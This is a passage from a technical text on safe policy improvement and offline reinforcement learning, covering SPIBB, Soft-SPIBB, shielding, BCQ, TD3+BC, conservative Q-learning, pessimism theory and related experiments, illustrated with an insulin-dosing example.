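| Estimated value | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | |
| Baseline | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 2.6 |
| Plain optimization | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4.0 |
| SPIBB | 0.1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| SPIBB with a cap | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 3.2 |

Plain optimization would always give dose D, based on eight observations. SPIBB leaves D at 20%. It also leaves A at 10%, even though A looks worst, because four observations are too few to rule it out. It gives C the whole 70% that the baseline split between B and C. If D really is as good as it looks, SPIBB misses most of the available improvement, with a value of 3.0 instead of 4.0.

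In the variant in the last row, the baseline's probability is only an upper limit for actions with little data. The new policy may then drop dose A, but it still can't give dose D more often than the baseline does.

### The safety theorem

For SPIBB without the cap, Laroche and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the new policy's return is at least $J(\pi_0)-\zeta$, where

$$\zeta=\frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge}\ln\frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}}\;-\;\big[\hat J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi_0)\big].$$

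$|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of situations and actions, $V_{\max}$ is a bound on the size of the return (without the factor $1-\gamma$), and $\hat J$ is the return in the model. The term in brackets is the gain the model predicts. It is never negative, because SPIBB could always have kept the baseline. If this gain exceeds the first term, the theorem certifies a real improvement.

The proof depends on the new policy copying the baseline on actions with little data. Because it does, the log contains the consequences of these actions in the right proportions, even when it has few examples of any single one. Laroche and colleagues combine each run of these actions with the well-observed action before it into one step. Every remaining step has at least $N_\wedge$ visits, and the square-root term bounds the model's error on each.

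This works only if the baseline collected the log, the algorithm has access to the baseline's action probabilities, and the numbers of situations and actions are finite. Under these conditions, the data requirement doesn't grow exponentially with the length of the task, as it can with importance sampling. For a fixed $V_{\max}$, the number of visits required grows only with the square of the planning horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$.

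Like other bounds on logged returns, the theorem covers only data error. If the error in a proxy reward inflates the value of a well-observed dose, SPIBB gives that dose all the free probability. The constraint toward the baseline also weakens as the log grows. Once every action has passed the threshold, the constraint disappears and SPIBB maximizes the proxy.

### Eight million visits in theory, ten in practice

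The starting point of Laroche and colleagues is a condition under which plain optimization in the model would already be safe, with no copying at all. Every action must appear in every situation at least

$$N_\wedge=\frac{8V_{\max}^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\,\ln\frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}$$

times. With 25 situations, 4 actions, $\gamma=0.95$, $V_{\max}=1$, $\zeta=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, this is

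$$\frac{8}{0.1^2\times 0.05^2}\times\ln\frac{200\times 2^{25}}{0.05}\approx 320{,}000\times 25.6\approx 8.2\text{ million}.$$

If the baseline takes an action only 1% of the time in a given situation, the log must contain about 820 million visits to that situation. These dimensions are those of the gridworld in the paper's first experiment. The baseline's return there is 0.4 and the best possible is 0.6, so a slack of 0.1 is half of the possible improvement.

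SPIBB's theorem has a constant twice as large, which quadruples the requirement to 33 million visits if one ignores the predicted gain. Laroche and colleagues suspect that half the constant would be enough but haven't proved it. The main text of their paper puts the theorem's logarithm outside the square root, which would raise the figure to 840 million, but the proof in the appendix correctly puts it inside.

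The experiments used thresholds of 5 to 100 visits in the gridworld and 10 in the main comparison on random environments. At a threshold of 10, the theorem allows the new policy's return to be 181 lower than the baseline's, before subtracting the predicted gain, though no return exceeds 1. The allowed loss first drops below 1 at a threshold of about 328,000 visits. So the theorem explains the algorithm's form, but the evidence that SPIBB is safe at the thresholds people use is entirely experimental.

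Some of the excess is easy to remove. The term $2^{|S|}$ allows an action to lead to any of the 25 situations, but a move in the gridworld has at most four possible outcomes. A designer who knows which four can replace $2^{25}$ with $2^4$, which lowers the requirement from 8.2 million to 3.5 million. Wienhöft and colleagues also pursue stronger guarantees for safe policy improvement in *More for Less* (2023). But most of the requirement comes from the factor $1/(\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2)$, which is 40,000 here, and knowing the possible outcomes does not reduce it.

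### How SPIBB did against its rivals

In the gridworld, the learner must cross a five-by-five board from one corner to the opposite one, and each move goes in the intended direction 75% of the time. Laroche and colleagues used logs of 10 to 10,000 trajectories, tuned the rival methods and reported the best setting for each.

| Method | Treatment of thin data | Result in the gridworld |
|---|---|---|
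| Plain optimization | None | Better than the baseline on average, far below it in the worst 1% of runs |
| Importance-sampling test | Keeps the candidate with the best lower bound | Nearly safe, with a failure probability set at 0.9 |
| Robust optimization | Maximizes the worst-case return over $\Xi$ | Worse than plain optimization on both measures |
| Reward adjustment | Subtracts $\kappa/\sqrt{N(s,a)}$ from each reward | Among the best on average, below the baseline in the worst 1% for small logs |
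| SPIBB | Copies the baseline | Just behind the best on average, slightly unsafe only with a low threshold and 10 trajectories |
| SPIBB with a cap | Never exceeds the baseline's probability | Among the best on average, above the baseline even in the worst 1% |

Plain optimization didn't improve steadily with more data, because the baseline takes some actions so rarely that even a large log contains only one or two examples of them. One lucky example can make such an action look excellent. Robust optimization, by contrast, produced policies that were too cautious. They stayed in the middle of the board, where the log had the most data, and never went for the goal.

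Reward adjustment worked well only when $\kappa$ was around 0.003. At 0.004 or more the learner avoided the goal, and at 0.002 or less it behaved like plain optimization. The theoretical value would have been about 100. Robust optimization and reward adjustment are also meant to include a final safety test against the baseline. Laroche and colleagues reported their results without this test, which failed every time and would have made both methods always return the baseline.

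The second set of experiments drew a new random environment for each run and varied the quality of the baseline. When the baseline was only slightly better than acting at random, plain optimization and reward adjustment had the best average performance and were also the safest, while SPIBB was too conservative on small logs. Copying a poor baseline limits improvement and adds little safety. With a baseline 90% of the way from random to optimal, the ranking in the worst 1% of runs reversed, and only the two SPIBB versions counted as safe. This standard of safety allowed some loss, since Laroche and colleagues regard a drop equal to half the distance between the baseline and the optimum as still good because the theorem permits some slack.

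The capped version, which lacks a proof, was usually safer than the original SPIBB. The likely reason is that a competent baseline seldom takes bad actions, so an action that is rare in the log is more often bad than good, and the capped version can drop it. When Laroche and colleagues collected the log with a random policy instead, an action's rarity no longer indicated its quality, and the original SPIBB did slightly better. With these random logs, both versions could fall below the baseline when the threshold was 10 or less and the log had at most 20 trajectories.

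Exact counts are useless in tasks with continuous situations because no situation recurs. The neural version of SPIBB uses pseudo-counts instead, which give more weight to logged examples of the same action when their situations were closer to the current one. The safety theorem doesn't extend to pseudo-counts. Laroche and colleagues tested this version on a simulated helicopter, with 300 runs per setting and logs of 10,000 to 30,000 steps. An ordinary deep Q-network, which trains a neural network to predict the value of each action, did worse than the baseline on average and got the lowest possible score in its worst 10% of runs. With SPIBB's rule added, the average beat the baseline at thresholds of 1 and above, and the worst 10% of runs did so at thresholds of 8 and above.

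### Soft limits, and a proof that failed

A hard threshold treats nine visits and none alike. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced it with a budget. In every situation the new policy must satisfy

$$\sum_a e(s,a)\,\big|\pi(a\mid s)-\pi_0(a\mid s)\big|\ \le\ \epsilon,$$

so that it may change the probability of any action, but changes to poorly observed ones use up the budget faster. Within this limit, the algorithm (Soft-SPIBB) moves probability from the worst-looking actions to those that promise the most value per unit of budget.

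For the four doses, with $e=1/\sqrt{N}$ and a budget of 0.2, moving all of dose A's 10% to dose D uses $0.1\times(0.50+0.35)=0.085$ of the budget. The rest allows another 19% to move from B to D. Dose D rises from 20% to 49%, and the average value becomes 3.28. That is more than either version of SPIBB achieves, but it depends on dose D, which has eight observations.

Nadjahi and colleagues gave two safety theorems. The first requires the new policy to be *advantageous*, meaning that in every situation its choices are on average at least as good as the baseline's, according to the baseline's estimated action values. Because their algorithms don't enforce this over repeated updates, Nadjahi and colleagues relied on the second theorem, which instead assumes that uncertainty doesn't grow too fast from one step to the next. The expected margin $e$ at the next step must be less than $1/\gamma$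 times the current margin.

Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, showed that very simple environments violate this assumption. Suppose a situation has a single action that leads to one of two equally likely outcomes. If the log has 200 visits to the situation, it has about 100 to each outcome. Margins are proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so the margin grows by a factor of $\sqrt2\approx1.41$ from the situation to its outcomes, but at $\gamma=0.95$ the assumption allows a factor of only 1.05. With $n$ equally likely outcomes, the factor is at least $\sqrt n$. In random environments like those in the earlier experiments, Scholl and colleagues found no case where the assumption held throughout at any discount factor above 0.6.

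The first theorem also needed correction, because its proof applied an inequality for averages of independent observations to a value computed from the model, which is not such an average. Scholl and colleagues instead use the average of the returns logged after each action, and add the advantageous condition to the algorithm as a constraint. They then prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the new policy is at most $\epsilon G_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ worse than the baseline, where $G_{\max}$ bounds the size of any single return. The proof requires the returns logged after an action to be independent, so it does not cover returns from overlapping stretches of one long trajectory.

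Scholl and colleagues used a simulated boat to see how much data such guarantees need. The boat gets more reward the closer it stays to the edge of a waterfall, and the task has 25 positions and five actions. The baseline scored 29.5 and the best policy 43.1, and they allowed a slack of 8. Under the theorem for SPIBB, a guarantee with that slack takes about 2.1 million visits to each combination of position and action at $\delta=0.05$. (Scholl and colleagues print 1.83 million, which corresponds to $\delta=0.95$.) They left SPIBB out of the test because it would only have reproduced the baseline.

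The repaired soft method has no such barrier. For the same slack and $\delta$, switching completely between two equally well-observed actions takes about 680,000 visits to each, but moving 10% of the probability takes only about 6,800. The gains were still modest. With a log of a million steps, the average over the worst 1% of runs was 32.1. A margin that uses the variance of the returns raised this to 35.4, and reached 33.7 with half the data, so in this case it needed at most half as much data to match the original margin. The guaranteed level was 21.5 throughout, and none of the 10,000 runs fell below it, so the bound is probably still much too loose.

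Scholl and colleagues also tuned every method for performance, setting the guarantees aside, and found the same pattern on both test problems. Methods that lower the estimated value of uncertain actions generally did best on average, while methods that restrict how far the policy may move from the baseline did better in the worst 1% of runs, especially with little data. The best of the restrictive methods was a soft one that counts only increases in an action's probability against its budget, and it too lacks a proven guarantee.

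### Adding a shield

Galesloot and colleagues apply their shield, a filter on dangerous actions, to the baseline as well as the search to keep SPIBB from copying a harmful baseline.

The shielding method uses the log to compute an interval for the probability of every transition, and then the worst-case probability, within those intervals, of reaching a target state without first entering an unsafe one. The shield removes an action if, even with the safest choices afterwards, the worst-case chance of failure is $\theta$ or more. It divides the baseline's probability for removed actions equally among the remaining actions, and SPIBB then improves on this shielded baseline. The designer must know the unsafe states, the target states and which transitions can occur, and every state must have at least one permissible action.

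The safety guarantee does not cover risk that accumulates over repeated actions. Suppose one action leads to an unsafe state 10% of the time and otherwise changes nothing, while a second leads straight to the target. With $\theta=0.2$, the shield permits the first action because the policy could still choose the second one next time. However, a policy that keeps repeating the first action will eventually reach the unsafe state. Galesloot and colleagues deliberately ignore this accumulated risk to keep the computation tractable. The improvement is also relative to the shielded baseline, not the original one.

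Galesloot and colleagues ran each experiment 1,000 times on four problems, the largest of which was a version of Pacman with 118,000 states, and used SPIBB thresholds of 3 or 7. With small logs, the shielded versions did better than the unshielded ones, both on average and in the worst 1% of runs. In Pacman, the shielded versions' worst 1% beat the unshielded average at every log size. With large logs, the difference mostly disappeared. They don't quantify how much data shielding saves.

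Much of the early advantage probably comes from information the designer supplies rather than from the log. In the random environments, an interval after three visits covers nearly the whole range from 0 to 1, and it takes about 480 visits to narrow the margin to 0.1. Until then, the shield depends almost entirely on knowing which states are unsafe and how the learner can reach them. The drawback was clear in Frozen Lake, where the learner must cross a grid without falling into a hole. With little data, the shielded policies avoided the holes but never reached the goal.

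## Training pessimistically on logged data with neural networks

A neural network can handle continuous situations, which SPIBB's exact counts cannot, because it can estimate the value of any insulin dose at any blood sugar reading. But it produces estimates even for doses that nobody has taken, and an algorithm that searches for the highest value tends to pick the doses that the network overestimates most. *Offline reinforcement learning*, which trains a policy on a fixed log without trying anything out, has to limit this tendency.

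### How value estimates run away

The network learns $Q(s,a)$, the total discounted reward to expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and following the policy from then on. (Values of this kind leave out the factor $1-\gamma$.) For each logged step with reward $r$ and next situation $s'$, training moves the estimate toward a target that contains another estimate:

$$Q(s,a)\ \leftarrow\ r+\gamma\,Q(s',\pi(s')).$$

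This update is called a *backup*. The action $a$ comes from the log, but $\pi(s')$ is the action the new policy would take next, and the log may contain nothing like it. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, called the resulting mistake *extrapolation error*. The errors need not be positive on average, but the policy tends to choose actions whose values are overestimated. For example, if ten doses are all worth zero and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of the ten estimates averages about 1.5.

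Backups can then amplify the error. Suppose a patient faces the same situation every day, and the log contains only 10-unit doses, each with a reward of 0.05. At $\gamma=0.95$, taking 10 units forever is worth exactly 1. Let the model be very simple, with a value proportional to the dose, so that it always rates 11 units 10% above 10 units. A policy that may choose either dose chooses 11, and the backup becomes

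$$Q(10)\ \leftarrow\ 0.05+0.95\times1.1\times Q(10)=0.05+1.045\,Q(10).$$

| Backups | Estimate for 10 units (true value 1) | Estimate for 11 units |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| 50 | 18 | 20 |
| 100 | 171 | 188 |

Another million days of 10-unit doses would not correct the estimate for 11 units. During online training, the policy would try 11 units and the result would correct the estimate, so the error can even be useful because it prompts exploration.

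Fujimoto and colleagues showed how severe this problem can be by training DDPG, a standard algorithm, to control a simulated one-legged robot. In one experiment, two learners trained on identical data, but only one chose the actions recorded in it. The other did much worse in every trial. A learner trained on an expert's log also failed to learn. It soon switched to non-expert actions that it rated more highly, and its value estimates diverged. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found a similar pattern on Atari games. Existing algorithms performed worse than the policy that had collected the data, and those that performed best also had stable value estimates.

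### Holding the policy to the data

One remedy restricts the actions that the policy may choose. In batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), the method of Fujimoto and colleagues, a second network $G$ learns to imitate the log. It proposes $n$ actions for the current situation, a third network adjusts each by at most $\Phi$, and the policy takes the one with the highest estimated value:

$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_{a_i+\xi(s,a_i)}Q\big(s,a_i+\xi(s,a_i)\big),\qquad a_i\sim G(s),\quad |\xi|\le\Phi.$$

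With $n=1$ and $\Phi=0$ this is pure imitation. As both grow, it approaches ordinary Q-learning.

Fujimoto and colleagues prove that a simpler version, with finitely many situations and actions, learns a policy at least as good as the baseline when starting from any logged situation. The proof assumes a deterministic environment, where one example of an action shows its consequences exactly. If outcomes are random, the sampling errors that SPIBB's threshold addresses can occur again. There is no such theorem for the neural version.

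Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, put several such methods into one framework, BRAC, which charges the policy for its distance $D$ from the baseline:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\,Q(s,a)-\beta\,D\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi_0(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big].$$

The designer can also subtract $\beta D$ inside each backup. The value of an action then includes a penalty for later departures from the baseline, whereas the formula above penalizes only the present one. In tests on four simulated robots, Wu and colleagues found that many of the complications in earlier methods were unnecessary. One of these methods adjusted $\beta$ automatically to keep the distance under a limit, but it almost never succeeded, and a well-chosen fixed $\beta$ did slightly better.

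The simplest version is TD3+BC, which Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, made by changing one line of an online algorithm and normalizing the inputs:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\text{log}}\big[\lambda\,Q(s,\pi(s))-(\pi(s)-a)^2\big].$$

Here a larger $\lambda$ means the policy is constrained less strongly toward the data. TD3+BC matched the performance of much more elaborate methods in less than half the running time, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents it as a strong baseline for comparison.

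In the dosing example, if the policy may choose any dose and the algorithm first divides $Q$ by its average size, $\lambda=2$ gives a dose of about 10.1 units. Each backup then multiplies the estimate by $0.95\times1.01=0.96$ instead of 1.045, so the estimate for 10 units stops growing and settles at 1.23, which is still too high. Once $\lambda$ exceeds about 11, the dose passes 10.53 units and the estimates diverge again. The penalty limits how far the policy exploits a wrong estimate but does not correct the estimate. *BRAC+* (2021) proves that, under mild assumptions, such divergence can occur in behavior-regularized methods in general.

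### Pushing down the values of unseen actions

Conservative Q-learning changes the estimates instead. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a term to the usual squared error between an estimate and its target $y$:

$$\min_Q\ \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\text{log}}\Big[\ln\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_0}\,Q(s,a)\Big]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{log}}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big].$$

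The logarithm of the sum is a smooth version of the maximum, so minimizing it mainly lowers the values of the actions with the highest current estimates. The next term raises the values of the logged actions. As a result, a high estimate stays roughly the same if the action has good support in the log and falls if it has none.

The guarantee is easiest to see in a simplified version that evaluates one fixed policy $\pi$ and pushes down the actions $\pi$ would take. With exact backups, the estimated value of a situation is

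$$\hat V(s)=V(s)-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\chi^2\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big].$$

The chi-squared divergence acts as a penalty here, although nobody chose it for that purpose. If the baseline gives a standard dose 90% of the time and a larger one 10%, and the new policy gives each dose half the time, the divergence is $0.25/0.9+0.25/0.1-1=1.78$. At $\beta=0.1$, each step with these probabilities lowers the estimate by 0.178. Chi-squared preference optimization later applied the same divergence to language models.

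This lower bound applies to the policy's average value in each logged situation, not to the value of each action. In the example, each backup lowers the estimate for the larger dose by 0.4 but raises the estimate for the standard dose by 0.044, because the new policy gives the standard dose less often than the baseline does. Kumar and colleagues can also bound each action separately by leaving out the term that raises the estimates for logged actions, but this makes the estimates much lower.

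With a finite log, $\beta$ must be large enough to outweigh sampling error. The required value grows without limit as the new policy approaches the baseline, because the penalty vanishes while the sampling error remains. The bound also holds only if the policy changes slowly. The proofs cover tables of values, linear models and some neural networks that behave almost linearly. Kumar and colleagues leave deep networks in general to future work.

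They also prove a safe-improvement theorem for the policy that exactly maximizes $\hat J(\pi)-\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\chi^2]$ in the model built from the log. As in SPIBB's theorem, the slack is a sampling-error term minus the predicted gain. Both the theorem and the lower bound account only for data error.

Conservative Q-learning did best on logs that mix good and bad behavior. D4RL, a standard benchmark, consists largely of logs from simulated robots. On its scoring scale, 0 is random behavior and 100 is an expert. On a mixture of random and expert data for a two-legged robot, conservative Q-learning scored 91, and no other method in the comparison scored above 3. Its results still fall as the share of random data rises, according to *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Fujimoto and Gu also found that its performance dropped sharply on many tasks when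 they removed implementation changes that weren't part of the algorithm's main idea, such as a different network architecture. They suspect that its designers chose these changes with the benchmark's data in mind. A hospital with one log and no simulator couldn't tailor the algorithm to its data in this way.

### Why data on one good policy can be enough

One theoretical reason to prefer low estimates does not depend on neural networks. Suppose one dose has an average reward of 0.6 over 400 trials and another has 0.9 over four trials. Subtracting a margin of $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of trials, gives low estimates of 0.55 and 0.40, so a pessimistic learner picks the dose with more trials.

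For a single decision, let $e_a$ be the margin for action $a$, and suppose every average is within its margin of the truth. A learner that picks $\hat a$ when $a^*$ was best then loses at most

- $2e_{a^*}$ if it ranks actions by the low end of the range,
- $e_{a^*}+e_{\hat a}$ if it ranks them by the average,
- $2e_{\hat a}$ if it ranks them by the high end.

The pessimistic learner's loss depends only on how well the log covers the best action. The other two learners' losses also depend on the action they choose, and they tend to choose actions with large margins. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) extends this to sequences of decisions. Its algorithm subtracts the bonus that online methods add to encourage exploration.

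What the log then needs is *single-policy coverage*, which one can measure by the largest ratio between how often a good policy $\pi^*$ visits a situation and takes an action there and how often the log contains that combination:

$$C^*=\max_{s,a}\ \frac{\mu_{\pi^*}(s,a)}{\mu_{\pi_0}(s,a)}.$$

For problems with $S$ situations and episodes of $H$ steps, *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) bounds the shortfall from the best policy after $n$ episodes by roughly $\sqrt{H^4SC^*/n}$, a factor of $H$ better than an earlier bound by Rashidinejad and colleagues (2021). Doubling the ratio $C^*$ doubles the number of episodes needed for the same bound. Requiring the data to cover all policies would be far more demanding, because a dose that the baseline gives once in a million times could push the ratio to a million, even if the dose is too dangerous for any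 good policy to use.

Jin and colleagues also prove that their algorithm is minimax optimal, meaning that no algorithm has a substantially better worst case. But Xiao and colleagues objected in 2021 that optimistic and neutral algorithms can be minimax optimal too, so this result alone doesn't favor pessimism. This is because none of the three limits above exceeds twice the largest margin, and no method can do much better than that if the best action may be the one with the least data. The case for pessimism therefore depends on expecting the log to cover good behavior well. That is reasonable when a competent baseline collected the data, but less so when the baseline is barely better than random, which is where SPIBB did worse than plain optimization.

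### Measuring the worst case against the baseline

Coverage guarantees compare the new policy with the best one the data support, and they usually hold only for a well-chosen degree of pessimism. With a poor choice, the policy may fall below the baseline. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid much of this sensitivity by being pessimistic about the difference between the two policies, a criterion they call *relative pessimism*. Petrik and colleagues had used a similar criterion with uncertain transition probabilities. Here the adversary is a value network $f$, the critic:

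$$\max_\pi\ L(\pi,f^\pi),\qquad f^\pi\in\arg\min_f\ L(\pi,f)+\eta\,E(\pi,f),$$

$$L(\pi,f)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\text{log}}\big[f(s,\pi)-f(s,a)\big].$$

$L$ is the advantage that $f$ assigns to the new policy's actions over the logged ones, and $E$ is the average squared error of $f$ in the backup equation. The critic is trained to fit the data while giving the new policy the lowest possible value relative to the baseline. A small $\eta$ lets it fit the data poorly, so $\eta=0$ is the most pessimistic setting.

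The no-worse guarantee takes three steps.

1. If $f$ is the new policy's true value function $Q^\pi$, then $L(\pi,Q^\pi)$ is exactly $J(\pi)-J(\pi_0)$.
2. $Q^\pi$ has no backup error. The critic could have picked it and instead picked something with an equal or lower objective, so $L(\pi,f^\pi)\le J(\pi)-J(\pi_0)$.
3. If the new policy is the baseline, $L$ is zero for every $f$. The maximum over policies is therefore at least zero, and the policy that attains it is no worse than the baseline.

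This argument does not depend on $\eta$. It assumes that the baseline collected the log, that the learner can represent the baseline, and that the critic can represent the true value function of every policy under consideration. It also assumes unlimited data and exact optimization. With $N$ logged steps, a shortfall remains, but it disappears as $N$ grows, provided $\eta$ grows more slowly than $N$. At $\eta=0$ the algorithm ignores the rewards and only imitates the baseline, so a user can start there and raise $\eta$ gradually.

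An earlier method by Xie and colleagues (2021) maximizes a pessimistic estimate of the new policy's own return. Cheng and colleagues built a neural version of this absolute method to compare with their relative one, and tuned $\eta$ separately for each method and log. On a running robot's log of mixed medium and expert data, the logged behavior scored 64, the relative method 95, and the absolute method 40. On one of the one-legged robot's logs, the relative method beat the logged behavior for values of $\eta$ from 0.01 to 10.

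It did badly when trained on human demonstrations. In a task of moving an object with a robotic hand, the demonstrations scored 86 and the learned policy scored 0.1. No other offline method in the comparison beat the demonstrations on this task either. Cheng and colleagues suspect that their networks couldn't represent the human behavior, which would violate the assumption that the baseline is among the available policies.

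### Good behavior from wrong rewards

These methods often work even when the logged rewards are wrong, although all of them treat those rewards as correct. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained about 16,000 policies with five algorithms after replacing the rewards in each log with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true rewards. For the one-legged robot, the resulting policies often did better than both the logged behavior and imitation, and some did better than policies trained on the true reward.

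This happens because a pessimistic algorithm assigns very low values to anything outside the log, so its policy favors staying in logged situations for as long as possible. Whether this leads to good behavior depends on the log. When the one-legged robot falls, the episode ends, so the long episodes are the ones in which it hopped well. Li and colleagues call this *length bias*. When training on wrong rewards, they also removed the final step of each fall, which made falling equivalent to leaving the data. Goal-reaching tasks have a similar bias if the recording marks success as permanent and cuts off failed attempts. If the log comes from an expert, the policy can stay within the data only by acting like the expert.

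The effect disappears without such a bias. The running robot's episodes all last 1,000 steps, so they have no length bias, and wrong rewards mostly gave results no better than imitation outside the expert log. The algorithms also depended more on the reward when the logs came from many different policies, because there were many ways to stay within the data and some were bad. More varied data, which usually helps when the reward is right, can therefore hurt when it is wrong. Results also depended on the algorithm. Conservative Q-learning with wrong rewards failed on nearly all the two-legged robot's logs, while two provably pessimistic algorithms generally did well where the length bias was strong.

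Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm finds a near-optimal policy if the reward is correct or if the data have a strong enough bias of the right kind. Such a bias protects against errors in the reward, but users have to check that their log has it. A year of insulin records has no length bias if every day's record is equally long. A proxy that rewards saving insulin would then pull the policy toward the smallest doses in the log, and pessimism would not prevent this. If the bias works against the behavior the user wants, even the correct reward may not produce it.

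The result also makes benchmark scores weaker evidence that an algorithm uses rewards well. Li and colleagues recommend training on wrong rewards as a control to see how much of the score remains.

### One large improvement or several small ones

Researchers have recently studied how the policy should move away from the data, as well as how far. Choi, Cho and Hong (2026), in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, compared TD3+BC with a version that divides the same total $\lambda$ among several policies. The first policy stays close to the logged actions, each later one stays close to its predecessor, and only the last is deployed. They tested 18 values of $\lambda$ on nine D4RL logs, with four runs each.

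| Total $\lambda$ | TD3+BC, mean score | TD3+BC, share of cases below 20 | Four steps, mean score | Four steps, share of cases below 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 | 66.6 | 0% | 69.1 | 1.9% |
| Above 3, up to 20 | 41.9 | 27.8% | 79.9 | 0% |
| Above 20, up to 80 | 19.3 | 66.7% | 41.4 | 37.5% |

TD3+BC did best at $\lambda=3$ and deteriorated quickly beyond it. With four steps, the useful range was much wider.

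The dosing example suggests why. At $\lambda=12$, TD3+BC moves to 10.57 units and the estimates diverge. With four steps, the first policy has a $\lambda$ of 3 and moves to 10.15 units. Since the first policy supplies the actions for the backups, the estimate for 10 units settles at about 1.4. The last policy still ends near 10.6 units, a dose the log supports no better than before. Choi and colleagues measured the same combination in their robots, where the first policy stayed closer to the data than TD3+BC did and the last one moved farther away.

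Moving the reference point may not matter. When Choi and colleagues instead held all the later policies close to the first one, the average score changed by less than a point, although scores on individual tasks differed widely in both directions. The wide range in the table also partly reflects hindsight, since they set its boundaries after seeing the results. When they chose $\lambda$ on two robots and tested it on the third, the four-step version averaged 78.4 against 74.8 for TD3+BC, but it was 8.9 points worse on the running robot.

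Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, ask what the best single update would be if the value estimates are known to be noisy. They treat the current policy as a prior belief and shrink each estimated advantage $\hat A$ according to its variance $\sigma^2$, where $\tau^2$ is the variance expected among true advantages. Maximizing the resulting objective with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ gives

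$$\pi'(a\mid s)\ \propto\ \pi(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2(s,a)}\,\hat A(s,a)\Big).$$

With $\beta=\tau=1$, an estimated advantage of 2 multiplies an action's weight by 5.0 if $\sigma$ is 0.5, but only by 1.2 if $\sigma$ is 3. So an uncertain action keeps roughly its old probability, much as in SPIBB, whereas a pessimistic method would lower that probability.

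Oren and colleagues report better aggregate performance on four D4RL tasks when they add their update to ReBRAC, which *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduced as a successor to TD3+BC. Their derivation assumes that the errors are unbiased and that their variance is known. Extrapolation error makes both assumptions hard to satisfy, because repeated maximization biases the estimates upward and a network's estimated variance can be low for actions missing from the data even when its value estimates are wrong.

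### Recognizing too little and too much pessimism

The clearest sign of too little pessimism is a predicted value far above the return the policy achieves. Kumar and colleagues measured this difference for the one-legged robot.

| Method | Medium and expert data | Mixed data | Medium data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative Q-learning | −43 | −11 | −7 |
| The same, without pushing logged actions up | −151 | −23 | −157 |
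| Policy held near the data (BEAR) | 66 | 1,399 | 4 |
| Lowest estimate of 20 networks | 24,050 | 2,470 | 885,000 |
| Lowest estimate of 2 networks | 3.7 million | 15 million | 26 trillion |

Taking the lowest of several networks' value estimates is a common precaution in online training, but it isn't enough with logged data, since all the networks can make the same kind of mistake. A moderate underestimate does little harm, because the policy depends on how the actions rank and not on their absolute values.

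Some runaway estimates are obvious without running the policy. If no reward exceeds 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.95, no value can exceed 20. An estimate below that limit can still be wrong, as the 1.23 in the dosing example was.

Too much pessimism is harder to notice, because the policy chooses nearly the same actions as the log and its return is about what plain imitation would achieve. A useful check is to train again with all rewards set to zero. If the policy hardly changes, the rewards had little influence on it. If the log has a strong length bias, the policy may beat imitation and still fail this check.

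Choosing a setting between the two is hard with only a log, since most published comparisons tune it by running policies in the simulator. When training stops also matters. Fujimoto and Gu found that the performance of offline-trained policies varied widely between late checkpoints, and between episodes with the same policy, which they did not see with online training. Someone with only a log can instead apply the high-confidence test to the final candidate, if the log is large enough to set aside data for the test.

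## Taking small steps from the current policy during online training

In online training, the learner tries out its policy, records the results, updates the policy and repeats. New results correct overestimates that would remain if the learner used a fixed log. A large update is still risky because the latest data come from the current policy, so the learner stays near its own latest version. Trying out a policy on a real patient could do harm, but the experiments below used simulators, games or text.

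### Mixing in a little of a better policy

Suppose the learner has found a second policy $\pi'$ whose actions look better on average than those of its current policy $\pi$. Switching to it completely is dangerous. If $\pi'$ comes from value estimates with a known largest error, the return can fall by up to $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times that error, or 198 times at $\gamma=0.99$. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proposed *conservative policy iteration*, which mixes in only a little of $\pi'$:

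$$\pi_{\text{new}}=(1-\alpha)\,\pi+\alpha\,\pi'.$$

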